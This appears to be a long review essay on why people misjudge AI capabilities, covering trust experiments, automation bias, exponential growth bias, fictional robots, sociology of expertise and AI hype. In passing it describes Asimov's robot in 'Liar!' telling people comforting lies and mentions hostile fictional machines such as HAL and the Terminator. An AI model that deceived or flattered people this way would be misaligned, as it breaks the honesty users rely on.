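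*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how far people generalise from a single answer. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them how it had answered another, and asked again. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and literature. For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers then looked for pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples in total.

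So one silly mistake does not lower trust everywhere. People seem to generalise between questions that look related to them, which causes trouble when the model's abilities follow a different pattern. Vafa and colleagues express this in a formula. Let t(x) be 1 if the model can answer question x and 0 if it can't, and let h(x) be the share of a person's questions that are x. The person's success rate is then

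Σ h(x) · t(x)

It depends on what the model can do and also on what people decide to ask it.

Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Its user soon notices this, asks it only arithmetic questions and always gets correct answers. A second model can also do advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A third of the answers are wrong. The second model is better, but its user gets worse results because they overrate it.

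The same habit can therefore make people underrate a model that fails at something easy and overrate one that succeeds at something hard. Vafa and colleagues used their data to simulate which questions people would give to different models. When mistakes were serious enough that people would use a model only if they felt sure of it, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones because people trusted them too much. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and today's have different weaknesses, but uneven ability causes this problem whichever tasks a model is weak at.

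Distrust can also spread from one AI system to others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched either an AI or a human do something harmful. Watching the AI raised suspicion of AI systems in general more than watching the human raised suspicion of humans in general. The experiment tested reactions to harmful behaviour, not incompetence, so it is only indirect evidence about how people judge machines' ability.

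When a person and an AI work together, the person may take the blame. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged technicians who succeeded or failed. Failure reduced trust in the technician on all three of the study's measures but didn't measurably change trust in the AI. The study did not test whether these two effects differed by more than chance, so the result is only a hint that people sometimes excuse the machine.

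### Too much trust

Experiments on people at work often find that they rely too much on AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite a study of consultants who used AI on a task it was bad at. Those who followed its output blindly were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. Researchers call this overreliance automation bias. They observed it long before chatbots, for example in people who missed problems that their automated decision aids had missed.

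*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that incorrect AI output can lead radiologists to abandon a correct diagnosis. It also describes a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster, but took 19 per cent longer with them. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since, so the figure is weak evidence about programmers today. But the experiment shows that people can misjudge what AI does for them even in work they know well and have just finished.

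These results are consistent with the ones on aversion. In experiments on aversion, people usually give an opinion of a machine or decide whether to use it at all, while in experiments on overreliance they already have the machine's answer, and checking it takes effort. A doctor could doubt that AI reads scans well and still accept its reading at the end of a long shift.

Qi and Wang use a mathematical model to work out the effects of underrating and overrating an AI. In their model, a worker has limited time and can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. A better AI lets the worker spend less time on each one. A worker who underrates the AI spends too long on each project, so improvements in the AI still help, but less than they could. A worker who overrates it takes on too many projects and does each one carelessly, and within a certain range a better AI can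 then reduce the total amount of successful work. The model does not show how often this happens.

### Extending curves as if they were straight

Someone who judges today's machines accurately can still underrate the pace of progress by misjudging growth. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew exponentially, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and asked them to predict later values. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

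One such series is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the series reaches about 22,000 five steps later. A person who instead adds the last difference, 93, five more times gets 613. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved people's answers.

The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) measured this exponential growth bias in a representative sample of Americans, using questions about interest. They described each person by a number α. If something grows at a rate r for n periods, the person thinks it will be multiplied by

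(1 + αr)ⁿ + (1 − α)rn

When α is 1, this is the correct formula for compound growth. When α is 0, it becomes 1 + rn, a straight line. If a task length of one hour doubles five times, r is 1, n is 5, and the correct answer is 32 hours. A person with an α of one half expects about 10 hours, and one with an α of 0 expects six. Levy and Tasoff estimated that about a third of Americans ignored compounding completely.

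The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test outside the laboratory. In March 2020 Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans thought of the virus's spread as a straight line. Telling people to avoid this mistake raised their estimates and made them more willing to support social distancing. This is more encouraging than the 1975 result, perhaps because the instructions dealt with a particular case that people cared about. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people made smaller errors when they heard how long the number of infections took to double than when they heard a daily growth rate.

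The same bias may not explain slow forecasts of AI progress, even though METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. METR reports its trend as a doubling time, the form that people handle best. Many other measures of AI are test scores, which can't rise above 100 per cent, so extending them exponentially would soon give wrong forecasts. The bias also can't explain why members of the public said in the 2023 AIMS survey that they expected artificial general intelligence within two years.

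Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allow a rough check on exponential growth bias, the tendency to ignore compounding. A straight line from the record when the survey opened through the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 reaches eight-hour software tasks between mid-2028 and early 2029. The superforecasters' median answer for that milestone was 2028, as the bias would predict. The experts and the public gave later dates than the straight line, so ignoring compounding can't fully explain their answers.

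## Fictional machines that are rigid, literal and logical

Most people met thinking machines in stories long before they used one. Many of these machines calculate perfectly, take every instruction literally and can't understand jokes. A popular explanation of why people underrate AI is that they still picture such machines when they judge real systems. This explanation requires that such machines are common in fiction and that seeing them changes what people believe about real ones. Researchers have studied both the stories and their audiences, but have rarely focused on this kind of machine.

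### Norman, Data and Speedy

In "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of the television series Star Trek, a group of androids takes Captain Kirk and his crew prisoner. The crew first confuses them by acting out nonsense. Kirk then tells Norman, the android that coordinates the others, that everything the swindler Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd announces that he is lying. Norman tries to work out whether the statement is true, keeps contradicting itself and breaks down, with smoke coming from its head.

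Data, an android officer in Star Trek: The Next Generation (1987–1994), is stronger than his human colleagues and calculates far faster. But in one episode he takes lessons from a simulated comedian and still can't tell what makes a joke funny. He also says "cannot" where his colleagues say "can't". This is an odd weakness for a computer, since a single simple rule can turn "cannot" into "can't", and the chatbot ELIZA was already swapping "you" and "me" in 1966. The writers presumably gave Data this habit because stiff speech sounds inhuman to viewers.

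The rule-bound robot comes mainly from Isaac Asimov. According to *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025), his three laws have governed robot fiction ever since. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that breaks the first law, and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In the story "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually tell the robot Speedy to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Speedy was expensive, so its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself. It approaches until the danger outweighs the order, then retreats until the order outweighs the danger, and ends up circling the pool for hours instead of going back to ask what to do, as a person would.

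Even these writers did not always portray machines this way. In Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot tells people comforting lies because it counts hurt feelings as harm. In his "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), a robot carves wood so well that people pay for its work.

### From a story to a low estimate

According to this explanation, people get their first picture of a thinking machine from fiction, and in that picture the machine calculates but can't improvise. When a real system writes a poem or makes a joke, people with that picture doubt that it happened or say the machine is only imitating.

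Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, gave the best-known account of how fiction could do this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story. Writers choose events because they are interesting, and have to commit to details. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero's weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus. Novelists can't write like that, so a story looks more certain than a forecast should.

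Yudkowsky thinks that viewers don't believe a film but still treat it like a case from history, because it comes to mind easily. Nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available," he writes. He caught himself making this mistake when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was arguing about a fictional man's medical history as if it were real.

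Yudkowsky reports that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first compare it to the Terminator, The Matrix or Asimov's robots. Roboticists report something similar in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* (2011), where they say people usually ask them about robots in films, not real ones. These anecdotes show that people think of fiction, but not that it changes their estimates of what machines can do. Also, most of Yudkowsky's examples are powerful and dangerous machines. If his account is right, it applies to them as much as to Data, and they would raise people's estimates.

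If the three steps are right, people should be most doubtful about machines' humour, art and feelings, and least surprised by feats of logic. Some results already described fit this. People list humour and personality among distinctively human traits, and most Americans think a machine would need subjective experience to match a good therapist. But forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics, which a logical machine should do best. Most of them were specialists, whose ideas of AI presumably come less from television. The public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem, as one might expect if they grew up watching characters like Data.

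Chatbots have turned out to be almost the opposite of Data. They talk easily, use contractions and can explain Mudd's paradox without breaking down, but they sometimes get facts wrong. Somebody who judged them by Data would expect them to be bad at jokes and reliable with figures. Yet Eom and colleagues found that most Americans already know AI can give a definite answer and be wrong. Whatever television taught them, they have since learned this from using AI or hearing about it.

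The charge of mere imitation also comes up in a 1989 episode of Star Trek, in which Data says that his violin playing only copies the techniques of two great violinists. Captain Picard replies that their styles are very different and that Data had to choose and combine them himself.

### What the stories contain

A few vivid examples can't show that rigid machines are typical of fiction. That takes a study of many stories.

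In 2018 the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* summarised four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others. It is a record of expert discussion, not a systematic review, and covers mainly the English-speaking West. The participants thought that stories about AI concentrate on machines with human bodies and on extremes of hope and fear. The machines have human bodies partly because films and television need actors. This may also help explain their stiffness, since an actor playing a machine has to show the audience that the character isn't human.

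Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who worked on the same project, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their humanity; they hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete; they hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will no longer need one another; and they hope for power over enemies but fear that the machines will rebel. The difference between each hope and its fear is whether humans stay in control, and people only need to fear losing control of a machine if it is capable. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the workshops, also found that control is a recurring theme in films about AI. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us*, based on more than 50 films, found that the fear has stayed much the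 same over the decades.

Peiro and colleagues used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by the words that occur together.

| Group | Share of classified text | Typical films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | The Terminator, RoboCop |
| Support | 22% | Star Wars |
| Relationship | 17% | Blade Runner, Ghost in the Shell |
| Production | 14% | Interstellar, The Imitation Game |
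| Rule | 12% | The Matrix, Eagle Eye |
| Institution | 8% | WarGames, 2001: A Space Odyssey |

The method does not fully justify the names of the groups. The words that mark the "support" group include "ship", "planet" and "falcon", so it consists largely of space battles. The main films in the "rule" group are about systems that trap or command people, although its name suggests machines like Norman and Speedy.

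*Robots in movies* (Oliveira and Yadollahi, 2024) studied the robots in 34 popular films and franchises. At the two extremes, some robots were violent and slightly more had exceptional social skills, so most relationships between humans and robots were friendships or feuds. Many of the robots could handle complicated social situations and do a range of human jobs, which real robots on sale could not. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that fiction mostly shows machines as awkward calculators. However, the study covered only popular films, and a robot can be a loyal friend and still take everything literally.

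In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) selected 115 examples of fictional AI with help from critics and writers. The examples fell into four groups: human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The team chose the examples for variety, so the study shows the range of fictional AI but not how common each kind is.

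None of these studies counted how often a fictional machine misses a joke, takes an order literally or fails to improvise. Rigid machines are familiar in fiction, but it is unknown whether they are typical, and the studies of social skills and control suggest that they aren't.

### What audiences expect of robots

Sarah Kriz and colleagues reported in 2010 that science-fiction films consistently give robots human-like powers of thought, and that these portrayals correlated with what people expected real robots to be able to do. If rigid machines in fiction lowered people's estimates, people who knew more fictional robots should expect less of real ones, but these findings suggest something closer to the opposite.

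Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer examined the link in more detail in 2019 by surveying 433 people online, most of them young, well-educated Europeans. On average, participants knew seven of the 16 robot films and series listed, but only 46 participants had ever met a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people. The researchers combined contact with real robots, news reports and knowledge of fictional robots into one measure of experience, giving contact the least weight. People one standard deviation above average on this measure rated robots' skills about 0.36 standard deviations higher. They also expected robots to play a larger part in daily life.

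Participants who knew more hostile characters, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, were more afraid that robots would threaten humanity. But news reports, real contact with robots, and knowledge of hostile and friendly characters together explained only 5 per cent of the variation in that fear. Although many films feature machines that outwit people, 43 per cent of participants expected robots would never be more intelligent than humans.

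Horstmann and Krämer also interviewed 13 students, nine of whom mentioned robot films. Eight expected robots to imitate human emotions, and ten said robots would not have emotions of their own. These answers are closer than anything in the survey to the belief that machines only imitate. But the sample is very small, and someone can deny that a robot has feelings and still think it can do a task.

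Older people gave similar results on fear. In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 people aged 60 to 86 and found that those who remembered more films with robots were less anxious about robots. Penn State reports that they were also less anxious if the robots they remembered were human-like or had aroused their sympathy. Everyone in the sample named between one and three films, so the survey can't show how someone who had seen none would feel. As in opinion polls, anxiety about robots is also a poor guide to how capable people think robots are.

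Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, came closest to testing whether people get their idea of robots from fiction. In her survey, 410 American adults first wrote down what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. She then asked them to name robot characters from memory, so her questions about fiction could not have influenced their descriptions. The characters they recalled, and what they thought of them, had little to do with how they had described robots. Sympathy for fictional robots did seem to carry over to how people judged a real robot they watched on video.

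That result counts against the explanation, but less than it seems to. People may absorb an idea from a programme whose characters they can't name. And if nearly all Americans have seen the same few robots, comparing Americans with one another can't reveal what they all learned from those robots.

Comparing countries might avoid this problem. According to the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), Western stories mostly feature aggressive machines, whereas Japanese fiction more often presents a friend or a tool, such as the robot cat Doraemon. Yet Japan was among the countries that agreed least with the statements about AI in Stanford HAI's comparison, whereas one might expect unusual enthusiasm there if stories had a strong influence. Countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether stories shape attitudes, and the statements were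 not about what AI can do.

In some cases, fiction has clearly shaped what people say. *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022) describes care workers who mentioned C-3PO, the fussy translator in Star Wars, and Rosie, the maid in The Jetsons. Both characters are sociable, whereas the real robots some of the workers had met were a vacuum cleaner and a bottle crusher. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked the British public what AI was, and a quarter said it meant robots. People could have got that idea without watching films, because British newspapers often illustrate articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator.

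So far, the surveys suggest that fiction raises expectations of machines, if it affects them at all. High expectations could still indirectly lead people to underrate real systems. Someone who judges AI by the standard of HAL may decide that a program that writes good contracts but can't run a spaceship isn't really AI, which would be a form of discounting. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

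### Real machines were rigid too

The rigid machine of fiction is partly based on real machines. The oldest fictional machines were nothing like Norman. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence, voices and vigour. Stiff machines appeared in fiction after craftsmen had built real mechanical figures. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman* (1816), a student falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton who dances with unnatural regularity and says little except "Ah, ah!". Other guests find her lifeless, but he hears deep feeling in her replies, which is an example of the ELIZA effect from 150 years before ELIZA was written.

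The mathematician Ada Lovelace made the most influential statement of the idea in 1843, when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She said it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The American Scholar's essay *No Ghost in the Machine* makes nearly the same point about today's computers.

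Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950, in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He thought her remark was justified by the evidence she had, but that it didn't show that no machine could ever do better. Some people took the remark to mean that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He blamed the mistake on a belief that whoever knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Chess shows that this belief is wrong, because a person can learn the rules in an afternoon and still have no idea which opening move is best.

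Turing expected critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from his own mind, not the machine. He replied that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us. He also proposed building a machine that would learn like a child, and predicted that its teacher would often not know what was going on inside it.

Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do is still literally true of AlphaZero, because DeepMind's programmers knew how to order it to learn. But the remark no longer sets a limit on what the machine can do. AlphaZero soon played better than anyone alive, so its programmers could not have told it which moves to play.

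In 1950, 16 years before Star Trek, critics were already saying that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, be friendly or do anything really new. Turing explained their view without mentioning fiction. He thought they were generalising from the thousands of machines a person sees in a lifetime, nearly all of them built for one narrow purpose. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later watched children play with electronic toys and draw on that experience to form their own ideas of what machines lack.

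Early AI programs gave people more such experience. According to Peiro and colleagues, the field began with the beliefs that programmers could define an intelligent system explicitly, that it should hold its knowledge as symbols and rules, and that thinking consists of formal operations on them. A medical program built this way might have a rule that a patient with a fever and a certain rash probably has measles. Such a program works well until it is given a case that nobody wrote a rule for. Douglas Lenat, who spent decades trying to give computers common sense, used to joke that a program for diagnosing skin diseases would diagnose his rusty car with measles.

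People who thought computers were rigid and literal in 1985, based on using them, were right. Those who kept that opinion after programs began to learn from examples now underrate machines, but they may have formed it by using office computers rather than by watching Star Trek's Data. Screenwriters had seen the same computers, so the stories and the opinion could both have come from them.

### How strong the causal evidence is

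The surveys have a further weakness, because people choose what they watch. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, people who liked technology had more experience of robots, real or fictional, and also thought more highly of robots' skills. The link between experience and expectations remained after the researchers controlled for attitudes to technology, but they could not control for everything. People who already believe robots are capable may seek out films about them or remember more of the characters. The participants also answered questions about fictional robots before saying what they expected of real ones, which may have brought the films to mind.

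A randomised experiment avoids these problems, and Banks mentions one by Martina Mara and Markus Appel, published in 2015. Before meeting a human-like robot, some people read a short science-fiction story about it, while others read a factual leaflet or nothing. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. Fiction can therefore change how people react to a machine, at least for a few minutes. But the experiment measured eeriness, so it doesn't show that fiction makes people doubt what a machine can do.

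The evidence that rigid fictional machines cause people to underrate AI is therefore very weak. To test the idea properly, experimenters would show some people a film with a machine like Norman, others a film with an inventive machine, and the rest a film with no machines. Some weeks later, everyone would say which tasks on a list today's AI can do, and the experimenters would compare the answers with what it can actually do. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, although it would cost little.

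## How groups and institutions keep estimates low

People also get their estimates of what machines can do from the groups they belong to. A young researcher learns from colleagues which claims about AI sound naive, and a trainee radiologist learns from older radiologists which parts of the job matter. Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied how such groups talk about machines, but they have seldom checked whether the groups' estimates were right.

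### Where people draw the line

In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), Steve Woolgar examined discussions of AI and of expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. He found that writers disagreed widely about how advanced the programs were, and that the discussions relied on loose meanings of "intelligence" and "expertise". Suppose a program contains every rule that a doctor can state. People who think expertise consists of rules can call the program an expert, but anyone who thinks it consists of whatever the doctor knows beyond the rules can deny this, and can deny it again after programmers add more rules. A whole profession can therefore show the AI effect without anyone changing their mind, because its members keep using the word "expertise" while it covers less and less.

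Woolgar's 1985 survey shows that the definitions were loose at the time, but not that people changed them as programs improved. Loose definitions also help people who want to promote AI, and Woolgar noticed a marked "rhetoric of progress" in the same discussions. He later wrote that debates about what machines can do "are the reverse side of the coin" to debates about humans. Vinkhuyzen and Whalen quote this passage in their report on service technicians who worked with an expert system.

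Sherry Turkle's *The Second Self* (1984) described people changing their view of what set them apart from machines. It drew on six years of interviews and observation across the United States, including work with children who were growing up with the first computer toys. Jean Piaget had found that children decided a wind-up toy was not alive once they realised that it didn't move by itself. The children Turkle studied asked instead whether a toy that played tic-tac-toe could think by itself. They came to regard computers as people's "nearest neighbors" because computers were intelligent, and said that people were different because people had emotions.

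These children didn't underrate computers at logic. They stopped seeing intelligence as what sets people apart and pointed to feelings instead, much as the adults in Santoro and Monin's experiments stressed distinctively human traits after reading about AI. This leads to low estimates of what machines can do only if people also think a task requires feelings, as most Americans think therapy does.

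The new distinction did not last either. In a passage from *Life on the Screen* (1995) reproduced by Elon University, Turkle says that people had come to grant computers some intelligence and were now arguing about whether the machines were alive. Two years later, American children were feeding and cleaning Tamagotchis, electronic pets that "died" if their owners neglected them. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes children who called such toys "sort of alive" because they loved them and wondered what the toys felt.

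In 2001 Turkle and her colleagues introduced 30 children to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Its main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it worked, including the instructions scrolling up a screen. Within minutes the children were treating Cog as a playmate again, although Weizenbaum had expected that explaining a program would destroy its magic. The children may have wanted a playmate more than an accurate opinion, so the result is better evidence about affection than about estimates of ability.

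### Professions and their territory

Adults may have a more practical reason to defend a line, because their income and standing can depend on it. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe their profession to keep rivals out. One of his cases was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who chose between two partly true descriptions of science depending on which rival he faced. He stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and worth pursuing even if it had no use when he wanted to set scientists apart from engineers.

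A profession can respond to a machine by emphasising whatever the machine can't yet do. The sociologist Alan Wolfe may have done this in a 1991 article in the American Journal of Sociology. According to The Washington Spectator, he argued that machines could not act in ambiguous situations, and that the human capacity to interpret such situations was the central feature of intelligence. Many sociologists study how people interpret situations, so he was defining intelligence by an ability that his own field studies.

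Gieryn's idea helps explain why people make such claims, but not whether the claims are true. Radiologists who said in 2016 that their job was more than reading images were defending their territory, and they were right. Researchers could test whether professional interest lowers estimates by asking judges and therapists which tasks AI can do in both professions. If each group said AI could do less in its own field, that would suggest bias, though it could also reflect each group's better knowledge of its own work.

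### Distance from the technology

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern in how sure people were that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the test results had doubts because they knew about the assumptions and awkward exceptions behind those results. People who were committed to the missile programme but did not produce the results were the most confident. Outsiders had strong doubts, especially those who favoured another weapon, such as bombers. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work is high at both ends and low in the middle.

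If AI follows the same pattern, executives and investors should be surer of it than the researchers who run the tests, and people outside the industry should be the most doubtful. Todd's comparison of forecasters fits this fairly well, since company leaders were slightly too optimistic and the public was far too pessimistic. But MacKenzie studied how certain people were, not how much ability they expected. Anyone can also try a chatbot, which nobody outside the military could do with a missile. The trough also doesn't show who is right, since engineers and outsiders can be equally unsure even though only the engineers know which results are weak.

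### Repairs that nobody notices

Trying a machine can also make people overrate it. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that users constantly repair a machine's mistakes without realising it. Pocket calculators were one of his examples. On an eight-digit calculator that drops any digits it can't display, 7 divided by 11 is 0.6363636, and multiplying that by 11 gives 6.9999996. The user reads this as 7 and credits the calculator with the right answer, although the user did the rounding.

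Weizenbaum had noticed something similar in people who talked to ELIZA, and Collins applied the idea to machines that do useful work. A manager who gets a slightly muddled summary from a chatbot may work out what it must mean and remember it as a good summary. Skilled users should be especially prone to this, because they correct such errors easily. Once a company lets the program run without a person, nobody corrects its output, and failures that were there all along become obvious.

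Collins nevertheless expected machines to remain limited. In a later presentation, he said he wanted to use studies of science to show that computers would not be able to mimic human performance until they were embedded in social life. Language models have had no upbringing, but they learned from text by people who had one. They can hold a fluent conversation, which looks like mimicry, but can't do everything an ordinary member of society does. Whether they refute Collins depends on what "mimic" means, which is the kind of flexibility Woolgar described.

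### Citing the failures of old models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) accused many AI researchers who work on language of implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman calls this underclaiming, the opposite of the exaggeration one might expect from researchers describing their own systems.

The main example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a misleading sentence to each passage in a test of how well programs answer questions about a text. People were not fooled, but the programs' scores fell sharply. Later programs did much better. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much a program's answers overlap with the correct ones.

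| Program | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, easier set | Altered passages, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 50 | 39 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |

By 2019 the errors on the altered passages had fallen by about half. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other widely cited papers made similar statements.

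Slow research also keeps estimates low. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and at another conference later that year it was two. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of very similar design, scored 96 per cent. Anyone reading the recent literature therefore saw the failures of old models alongside the successes of new ones, which made the successes hard to believe.

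Researchers also quoted scores from tests that were designed to defeat the models. If testers keep only the questions a model gets wrong, that model will score zero on them however good it is. Such a test can help developers find weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure ability.

Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to make it fail. The rule applies only to failures because reports of them go out of date sooner than reports of successes. Developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next one and fix its failures.

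The motives were often respectable. Careful analysis takes time, and studying an older model lets researchers check that they can reproduce earlier results. Some researchers may also stress limitations to discourage companies from using harmful systems. Bowman thought this would backfire, since a company that sees a system working has little reason to trust critics who say it doesn't. Bowman chose examples that illustrated the problem and did not count how many papers erred in each direction, so the examples show that underclaiming occurred in respected work, but not that it was more common than exaggeration.

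### How hype makes doubt safe

An obvious objection is that companies exaggerate far more than researchers understate, and to a much larger audience. The sociologist Robert Dingwall describes "the hype of a snake oil industry" that wants money from naive investors and favourable regulation from gullible politicians, and compares it to cryptocurrencies. Bowman largely accepts the objection and says hype is probably worst in companies' publicity and in the media.

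Companies' exaggerations probably reach more people than researchers' papers about BERT, but exaggeration doesn't necessarily raise the public's estimates, because people learn to disbelieve it. Machine translation is an example. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English, and some of those involved expected to solve the problem within three to five years. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and most of the funding disappeared.

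In 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system translated as well as professionals. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, recalls that other researchers found the experiment flawed, but adds that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. Someone who had dismissed every such announcement since 1954 would have been right for decades, with no particular reason to notice when that stopped being true. Sharoff also accuses people who warn about superintelligence of overclaiming, but a warning about future machines needn't exaggerate what present ones can do.

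If three in ten announcements of a breakthrough hold up, a person who dismisses them all will be right seven times in ten. If the share that hold up later rises to seven in ten, the same habit will usually be wrong. Bowman makes a similar point about researchers, writing that if impressive scores usually lead to disappointment, "it is rational to treat new encouraging results with extreme skepticism". The mistake is to stay as sceptical without checking whether the disappointments have continued.

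Doubt is also safer for a researcher's reputation. According to Bowman, reviewers already catch many exaggerated claims, but a negative claim can pass as modesty. A researcher who believes a false announcement looks gullible as soon as it fails, while one who doubts a true announcement is wrong along with many others. Some sceptics are remembered for their mistakes, as Piet Hut was when people kept quoting his estimate that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, but most of those who agreed with them are forgotten.

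Journalists have reasons to pick stories at both extremes. Bowman's example of press hype is a 2017 Huffington Post story that claimed Facebook had switched off a robot because it had invented a language. On social media, people enjoy sharing a famous model's failure at something a child could do. A model that has become slightly better at contracts makes a poor story of either kind. Someone who follows only the popular stories will hear about machines that are out of control and machines that can't count, which may help explain why fear and low estimates often go together in surveys.

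### Progress that few people see

A chess champion who loses every game to two programs can't tell which is stronger. Chatbot users increasingly have the same difficulty. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Although anyone can notice that a chatbot has learned to add, only a few specialists can judge the later results. A person who uses a chatbot to polish emails may have seen no improvement since 2024.

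Much of the work also takes place inside AI companies, where few outsiders ever see AI doing it. Patel cites OpenAI's report that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both companies benefit from appearing to move fast, spending doesn't measure results, and "leads" could mean several things.

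Many people also judge AI by its weaker models. By August 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had set most of that year's records in mathematics and programming. That month, just after the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, and the share of subscribers to the company's Plus plan from 7 to 24 per cent. The shares have probably grown since, but a free user's experience may still be a poor guide to the best models.

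### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People who use the best models every day can also find it hard to believe the headline scores, because they keep seeing silly mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured such mistakes with 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

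The team at Google collected popular social media posts about elementary errors, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be simple, familiar and shocking to get wrong, and at least one of five recent models had to fail it at least once in four attempts. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and measured how often each was right on a single try and how often it was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

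The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on one try. When scored on consistency, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best scored 92.4 per cent. The least consistent model, in a group that included smaller and faster ones, scored 18.6 per cent on consistency but almost 99 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough.

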